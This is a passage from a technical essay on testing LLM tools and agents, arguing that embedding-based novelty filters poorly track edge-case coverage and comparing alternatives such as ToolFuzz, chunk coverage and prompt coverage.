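Some designs avoid this steady tightening. VOYAGER compares candidates with only ten anchors and gradually lowers the gain it requires. It also limits a run to 200 rounds. With up to three prompts per round and ten candidates per prompt, a run produces up to about 6,000 candidates, so it would miss its target of 500 examples if fewer than about 8% passed.

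### A tool with one thing to say

TMDB, the film database in DRAFT's experiments, has a tool that lists the official genres of TV shows. According to DRAFT's rewritten description, the tool "does not require any input parameters". A user could ask what genres of TV show exist or which categories a series can belong to, but both questions lead to the same call and the same list. An optional setting, such as the language of the genre names, would allow a little more variety.

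DRAFT still asks for up to five sufficiently different queries about this tool. The Explorer's prompt also tells it to include the required parameters and be as specific as possible, although the tool has no parameters. The Explorer could pad the question with a story about a student writing an essay on television, or it could ask which genre has the most viewers, which the tool can't answer. If no such query had a low enough similarity score, the published algorithm would keep trying forever.

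The endless loop, a flaw in DRAFT's published design, evidently didn't occur with the genre tool. The tool's final description shares few phrases with the original, so the stopping rule can't have ended the process after the first round, and at least one more query must have passed the filter. Qu and colleagues report no case of the loop.

Another TMDB tool returns the most recently created TV show, so its response keeps changing. The same query could return a full record one time and a record with empty fields the next, and DRAFT's description includes a warning about the empty fields. Repeating a query may therefore be a useful test of this tool, but a filter that compares only queries would reject the repeat.

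### Rewording, padding and nonsense

Superficial rewording can get past filters. The first two queries in DRAFT's published run led to the same failed call, though it is unknown whether the second was a retry.

VOYAGER's outputs also tended to be longer than those of the simpler methods, and Amballa and colleagues regard length as a legitimate source of variety. To test its effect, they asked for poems of at most 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) with every method. VOYAGER still had the highest Vendi score, at 8.17, against 6.65 for the topics-first method and 3.30 for the plain prompt, so length doesn't explain most of its advantage. In a test set, though, long requests may be unlike what real users type. STELLAR-D's prompt for navigation requests prevents this by allowing at most 12 words.

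People also noticed the added variety in VOYAGER's output. Three annotators rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) without knowing which method produced them. Pairs of sports sentences averaged 3.82 for VOYAGER and 2.16 for the plain prompt, and pairs of mathematics questions averaged 3.72 and 1.56. At least on these two tasks, the variety gained by rewriting the prompt was not just an artifact of the encoder.

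A novelty filter could accept irrelevant or nonsensical queries because it measures whether a query is different, not whether it makes sense. Sorokin and colleagues had two experts review 50 navigation requests from their generator, and on average the experts judged 93.5% of them valid. If the other 6.5% were odd enough to pass a novelty filter 80% of the time, while valid requests passed 20% of the time, invalid requests would make up 22% of the accepted set. If the archive then filled up and valid requests passed only 5% of the time, that share would rise to 53%. These pass rates are invented, but they show how a filter could make a small quality problem much worse, especially late in a run.

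### Limits, logs and stopping rules

The simplest protection is a retry limit and a rule for what to do when the generator reaches it. The program can skip the query or run the least similar of the failed attempts, as adaptive random testing would. The second option always produces a test, but for the genre list that test would probably be a repeat. For a tool without parameters, it makes more sense to skip the filter, call the tool once, and perhaps call it again later to see whether the response has changed.

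Showing the generator the nearest match at least tells it what to avoid. The prompt should also name the kind of difference the tester wants, such as a new parameter value or a different expected result, or the generator may only change the wording. Showing the match could also lead the generator to repeat the same idea, as in the fixation that Deng and colleagues describe, so this remedy needs testing too.

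A validity check should test whether the tool can answer the query and whether the call contains everything it needs. A simple rule against unfilled placeholders would have caught the first two calls in DRAFT's published run. If a language model does the checking, it should check only candidates that pass the similarity filter, because the filter takes much less compute.

The program should log every rejected candidate with its score, nearest match and attempt number. A tester can then test whether reflection helps by randomly choosing between reflecting and resampling after each rejection. Comparing first attempts with reflected retries would be misleading, because retries occur mostly on tools for which new queries are hard to find. About 80 rejections per group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 40%. The tester should also compare validity, since reflection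 could raise the pass rate by producing stranger queries.

Repeated rejections can also be a signal to stop, but a short streak is weak evidence that the acceptance rate is low. At an acceptance rate of 45%, five rejections in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 10% with the same confidence takes 29 in a row, which is far too many for a tool that needs only five queries. For small jobs, cost is a more practical guide. If a candidate costs 9 cents and another accepted query is worth at most a dollar, the run should stop once the acceptance rate drops below 9%.

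Before stopping, the tester should read some of the rejected candidates beside their nearest matches. If a candidate and its match would test different things, the threshold is too strict. If the candidates are real repeats, the tool may still have untested behaviours that the generator isn't covering, so it is worth trying a new prompt or a different generator once. If that also produces only repeats, further retries are probably a waste of money.

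## Whether distance between queries tracks coverage of edge cases

Better thresholds and retry rules help a filter only if queries that read differently also make the system under test behave differently. Suppose a restaurant's booking tool has already handled "Book a table for 2 people on Friday". The request "My partner and I would like dinner with you this Friday" is worded differently but leads to the same call, so a text filter may well accept it even though it repeats the earlier test. "Book a table for 0 people on Friday" differs from the first query by one character and might crash the tool, but the filter would probably reject it. DRAFT's television-credits run contained both kinds of pair.

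In a search for edge cases, wrongly rejecting a query is a more serious mistake than wrongly accepting one, because edge cases often differ only slightly from ordinary inputs. For example, zero is next to one, and a valid ID can differ from an invalid one by a single digit. Generators also tend to write common values first, so the filter usually rejects the edge case rather than the ordinary input.

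### How similar an edge case can look

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a drift guard, a check meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The guard raises an alarm only when the similarity between the two is below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. A novelty filter with the same encoder and a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected all 56 as repeats.

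A different threshold would not solve the problem. Fifteen rewrites that kept the meaning scored between 0.869 and 0.993, a range that overlaps almost completely with that of the rewrites that changed it. When Frias compared individual scores, rewrites that changed a quantity or unit scored lower than faithful ones in only 16% of comparisons in one set of texts and 7% in another. A filter strict enough to reject the faithful rewrites would therefore also reject most of those that changed a quantity or unit.

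This happens because changing a word or two can reverse an instruction, while paraphrasing it changes nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the reversal got the lower similarity score in 79% to 90% of comparisons with the two best encoders. Embeddings capture some of the difference in meaning, but differences in wording usually outweigh it.

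Frias also tested a redundancy filter from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. The filter is essentially a novelty filter for documents, with a default threshold of 0.95. When two texts disagreed, it dropped one as redundant between 20% and 90% of the time. These rates may not apply to test queries, because the texts were mostly short instructions and hypotheses, the main collection had only 80 pairs, and one person labelled them.

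Other work supports this. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by two unimportant words had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on synthetic financial text and found that they generally captured numerical details poorly, such as the difference between growth of 2% and 20%. Many edge cases for tools depend on this kind of detail.

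### Varied wording and varied arguments

Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, distinguish two kinds of variety in requests to tools. Linguistic diversity is variety in how users phrase their requests, and argument diversity is variety in the values in the calls, such as city names or stock tickers. A set of requests about share prices could have a hundred phrasings and still be mostly about Apple.

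Their method chooses a tool, then the argument values, and only then writes a matching request. For both the values and the wording, a language model proposes several candidates, and the program keeps those that add most to a diversity score:

D(c; E) = D(E ∪ {c}) − D(E),

where E is the set of items chosen so far and c is the candidate.

To measure argument diversity, Greenstein and colleagues drew 20 values for each type of argument and compared them with values from two published datasets, ToolACE and APIGen. They also prompted a model repeatedly for values as a simple baseline. The two comparisons cover different types of argument.

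| Comparison | Measure | New method | Published dataset | Repeated prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ToolACE | Cluster entropy | 4.32 | 3.40 | 1.85 |
| With ToolACE | Compression | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| With APIGen | Cluster entropy | 4.32 | 3.84 | 2.35 |
| With APIGen | Compression | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Cluster entropy measures how evenly the values spread over groups of similar values. The new method scores close to the maximum for 20 values, log₂ 20 = 4.32, so practically every value is in its own group. ToolACE's 3.40 is equivalent to about 11 equally common groups, and the 1.85 from repeated prompting is equivalent to fewer than four. The compression measure is a fairer test because the new method optimizes cluster entropy directly and does not optimize compression.

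The three methods differed less in the variety of their requests. Cluster entropy was 10.77 for the new method, 10.67 for APIGen and 10.40 for ToolACE. The maximum for a set of about 1,793 requests is 10.81. By this measure, ToolACE's requests were nearly as varied as possible, even though many of its argument values were alike.

Greenstein and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on equally large samples from the three sources. On BFCL, a standard tool-calling benchmark, the model scored 85.2% after training on the new data, 77.8% with ToolACE and 77.1% with APIGen. The new data differed from the others in both wording and arguments, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of diversity helped.

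Another of their results is closer to testing. The model trained on ToolACE got 69.0% of APIGen's requests right but only 46.8% of the new ones. The model trained on APIGen got 63.2% of ToolACE's requests right and 48.8% of the new ones. Both models therefore failed more often on the new, more diverse set, although it may have contained more difficult types of request. Greenstein and colleagues did not count how many different failures there were.

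### Why a diversity score is a circular test

Queries that pass a filter will score as varied under the filter's own encoder, which is a problem for Lingo and Chhajer's count of near-copies and, to a lesser extent, for VOYAGER's Vendi scores. A Vendi score can also rise when coverage does not. For example, 50 requests for a shop's opening hours, each in a different style, may have fairly distinct embeddings, but the system under test does the same thing each time.

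Measuring with a second encoder helps only partly, because encoders share many weaknesses. All nine encoder configurations in Frias's experiment almost perfectly separated pairs with high word overlap from pairs with low overlap, but they were much less reliable at detecting a changed decision.

In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made language models forget a topic and then asked them for ideas about it. When the topic was backpropagation, the ideas had significantly different embeddings from an ordinary model's, but a language model judge found no significant difference in novelty, usefulness or feasibility. They warn that embedding distance can mix differences in content with differences in style.

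Frias's experimental design suggests a better way to check a filter. For each of several archived queries, a tester writes four candidates, one for each combination of similar or different wording with the same or different behaviour. The tester runs the candidates to confirm their behaviour and counts the filter's mistakes in each group. All four groups are necessary because almost any filter would look excellent if tested only on near-copies that behave the same and unrelated queries that behave differently.

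### Coverage measured inside the system

Testers can avoid the circularity by measuring which parts of the system the inputs reach. Three recent papers do this for document retrieval, programs written from prompts, and ordinary code libraries. None of them tested choosing queries by embedding distance, so their results concern alternatives to a novelty filter.

**Chunk coverage.** Many chatbots look up passages in a document collection before answering, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The system splits the documents into passages called chunks, embeds them, and retrieves the few whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, measure the share of chunks that at least one test retrieves:

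CC(T) = |∪ R(q)| / |C|,

where R(q) is the set of chunks retrieved for query q, the union is over all queries in the test set T, and C is the set of all chunks. If every query retrieves the same three chunks out of 100, coverage is 3%, however different the queries sound.

Kim and colleagues ordered the queries in one medical and four financial datasets so that each query retrieved as many unseen chunks as possible. On average, this order reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as random order. They also report a 10% to 25% improvement in APFD, a score for how early a test order reveals faults, but that range omits two of the medical results, a gain of less than 1% and a loss of about 3%.

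The fault counts are also partly circular. Kim and colleagues treat two failures as the same fault if the overlap between their retrieved chunks, measured as Jaccard similarity, exceeds 0.8. By this definition, an order that favours new chunks will tend to find new faults early. They report that varying the cutoff from 0.6 to 1.0 made almost no difference. This is expected, because with three chunks per query the overlap can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so all these cutoffs group only queries that retrieve exactly the same chunks.

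A novelty filter on the query text is easier to justify for a retrieval-based chatbot than in most settings, because the retriever also compares embeddings. If the filter uses the same encoder as the retriever, two queries with nearly identical embeddings will usually retrieve the same chunks. Comparing the retrieved chunks is still more reliable, and it doesn't require the chatbot to write an answer.

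**Prompt coverage.** Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, test programs that a language model has written from a prompt. They split the prompt into separate requirements and estimate which ones the tests cover. To do this, they artificially increase the attention that a model pays to one requirement and see whether a given test then seems less surprising to it. Test T covers requirement R if

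H(T | prompt with R emphasized) − H(T | prompt) < τ,

where H measures the model's surprise and τ is a cutoff of zero or slightly less.

One of their examples shows how this can point to a missing edge case. A function must average the whole numbers from n to m and return −1 if n is greater than m, but a faulty program omits the second rule. Tests with the inputs (1, 5) and (7, 13) run every line of the program and pass. The input (7, 5) reveals the fault, although it differs from (7, 13) by only one number. Code coverage can't detect the gap because the missing rule has no code to run.

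Tambon and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano to write extra tests for faulty programs that had passed their existing tests. They told the model either which requirements or which lines of code lacked coverage.

| Benchmark | Faulty programs | Detected with prompt coverage | Detected with code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 43 (48.9%) | 16 (18.2%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 39 (57.4%) | 16 (23.5%) |

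The paper's "30+% more faults" is a difference in percentage points, and prompt coverage found about two and a half times as many faults as code coverage. Some of this advantage may have come from better expected answers rather than better inputs. With code coverage, the prompt to GPT-4.1-nano included the faulty program, which may have made its expected answers less accurate. If we count every input that made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, the totals are 81 for prompt coverage and 54 for code coverage on HumanEval+, and 52 and 35 on LiveCodeBench, or about one and a half times as many.

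In *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write email addresses and web colour codes. An automaton, a network of states with permitted steps between them, keeps each output in a valid format. Their steering method counts how often earlier outputs took each step and makes rarely used steps more likely.

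They ran 1,000 outputs from each method through two Python libraries and measured branch coverage, the share of the branches at the code's decision points that the inputs took. The table also shows their results for state coverage (the share of the automaton's states visited) and the Vendi score, which they based on shared stretches of characters instead of embeddings.

| Input and method | Vendi score | State coverage | Branch coverage |
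|---|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary | 702 | 18.6% | 46.19% |
| Email, ordinary at temperature 1.5 | 792 | 23.3% | not given |
| Email, steered | 708 | 95.3% | 59.08% |
| Colour, ordinary | 98 | 17.0% | 78.04% |
| Colour, ordinary at temperature 1.5 | 143 | 31.5% | not given |
| Colour, steered | 170 | 62.5% | 83.18% |

Steering raised branch coverage by 12.89 percentage points for email addresses and 5.14 for colours, but it raised the Vendi score by less than 1% for email addresses and by 73% for colours. Raising the temperature gave email addresses the highest Vendi score, but those addresses visited only about a quarter as many states as the steered ones. None of the ordinary addresses used quotation marks before the @ sign, which is unusual but valid.

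The results show that a large rise in textual variety can accompany a small rise in code coverage, and vice versa. However, two libraries are too few to establish a general pattern, and an embedding-based score might behave differently.

### ToolFuzz: searching for failures directly

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) searches for requests that make a tool fail, without trying to spread the requests out. It tests agents (language models that call tools) and looks mainly for failures caused by incomplete or misleading tool documentation.

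To find runtime errors, a program generates many arguments in the tool's required format and keeps those that crash the tool. A language model turns each into a natural request, and the agent tries to carry it out. If the tool crashes again, the request counts as a failure. For example, one map tool crashes on any search of 100 characters or more, a limit missing from its documentation.

For wrong answers, a language model writes a template such as "Find [venue] in [city]" and fills it with synonyms. ToolFuzz reports a problem only if three checks all fail:

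- The agent makes the same call for every version.
- The tool returns the same result for every version.
- The agent's answer broadly agrees with what a language model expects.

Rewording a query can matter when the system under test is an agent, because the agent may translate different wordings into different calls. In one example, an agent received four requests for a food shop in San Jose, worded with "supermarket", "grocery store", "food market" and "grocery market". The first returned ten results and the others returned none. A novelty filter might well reject the last three as repeats of the first, and the tester would then miss the fault.

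Milev and colleagues compared ToolFuzz with prompting GPT-4o to write requests that would break the tools. The table covers runtime errors in 65 tools.

| Method | Requests tested | Failing requests | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |

All three methods found about the same number of distinct errors, but ToolFuzz needed about 80 requests per error, compared with 487 and 759 for the others. Ranking the methods by number of failing requests would have reversed the order. ToolFuzz had a clearer advantage in finding wrong answers, with 622 confirmed cases against 11 and 15, although 46% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The experiment included no embedding filter, so it is unknown whether filtering out GPT-4o's repetitive requests would have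 closed the efficiency gap.

### Does embedding diversity predict faults?

The closest direct test on text is an experiment in which Yoon and colleagues ordered tests for prompt templates. Their compression-based distance found failures significantly earlier than random order, but a distance based on Sentence-BERT embeddings did not. The table shows APFD on a scale from 0 to 100, where random order scores about 50.

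| Task | Embedding distance | Compression distance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 26.1 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| Following directions | 48.7 | 82.6 | 48.3 |
| Classifying encyclopedia entries | 66.6 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Judging product reviews | 59.7 | 45.9 | 52.2 |

Embedding distance seems to work better on tasks that depend on a text's topic or tone than on those that depend on its exact details. It averaged 52.3 on the 20 tasks from a collection of more general language tasks and 48.6 on the 26 tasks from a reasoning benchmark, while random order averaged 49.9 on both. Its worst result was on counting, which fits the evidence that encoders handle numbers poorly.

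Yoon and colleagues reordered a fixed set of tests, whereas a novelty filter rejects some. They also counted all failures, not distinct kinds of failure. Still, their experiment gives little reason to expect that greater embedding distance will reliably lead to more failures.

Evidence from image-recognition networks is more favourable. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measured the variety of a set of images by the volume that their features span, the same idea as in VOYAGER. A separate network, VGG-16, extracted the features. Across four datasets and five networks, sets with a larger volume tended to reveal more faults. Measures of how much of the tested network the images activated showed no such relationship.

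Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults by clustering misclassified images according to their features and the type of mistake. This keeps similar mistakes from inflating the count, but it may also create some of the correlation between feature spread and fault count, since images with widely spread features are more likely to fall into different clusters. STELLAR-D's failure clusters have a similar weakness.

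Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that diversity measures were particularly weak at identifying failures caused by small changes to an input. Measures designed to find inputs likely to be misclassified consistently did better.

The two results on images are compatible. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used natural images, and a more diverse sample of these can include more kinds of difficult cases. A slightly altered image stays close to the original, so including it adds little to a diversity score. An edge-case query, such as a request for a table for zero people, is more like a slightly altered image than a new natural one.

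### Filtering on more than the wording

A tester can avoid some of a novelty filter's mistakes, while still using little compute, by comparing more than the text. In the booking tool example, suppose the archive contains the successful request for two people on Friday. The table shows what three filters would probably do with new candidates.

| Candidate | Tool's response | Text filter | Exact-call filter | Response filter |
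|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My partner and I would like dinner with you this Friday" | Confirmed | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| "Book a table for 3 people on Friday" | Confirmed | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| "Book a table for 0 people on Friday" | Error | Reject | Accept | Accept |

When the system under test is a tool, the call it receives matters more than the wording of the query. DRAFT's Explorer writes the call's parameters along with the query, so a program could compare the parameters before running anything. It should compare them as separate values, because if they were added to the text before embedding, detecting a changed digit would depend on the encoder.

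Exact comparison is too lenient because it treats any unseen party size as new. Grouping values into ranges solves this. For party size, the groups might be missing, negative, zero, one, typical, the maximum and just above the maximum. The filter can then accept a few queries from each group and reject the rest. The tester has to know or guess the party size limits, so this works best when the documentation gives them.

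When the tests are for an agent, the filter should reject a candidate only if both its wording and its expected tool call resemble those of an earlier test. This keeps rewordings like ToolFuzz's, as well as similarly worded queries with important differences in their parameters.

Filtering on responses is the most direct way to remove repeated behaviour, but the system has to run every candidate. This suits fast and inexpensive tools, and it can still save time if a person reviews the accepted tests. The filter should usually compare the type of response, such as the error code and which fields are present, because in a full-text comparison every new customer name or booking number would look like new behaviour. Recording which branches of code ran gives a more detailed comparison when the tester has access to the code.

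A filter can keep separate archives for successes, refusals and different errors, and compare each test only with others that had the same outcome. If a request for zero people fails and an otherwise identical request for two succeeds, the filter won't discard either for resembling the other. This requires running each candidate test before filtering it.

Testers can choose which outcomes to compare based on their goal. Sorokin and colleagues measured distance only from known failures, which suits a survey of what can go wrong. Yoon and colleagues' comparison with passing tests suits a developer trying to understand one fault. That comparison improved results significantly for every distance measure they tried, although the average gain with compression distance was only about 1%.

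Tests that a developer writes for zero, a missing value or the highest permitted number should skip the text filter. They are meant to resemble ordinary requests, and there are usually few enough to run them all.
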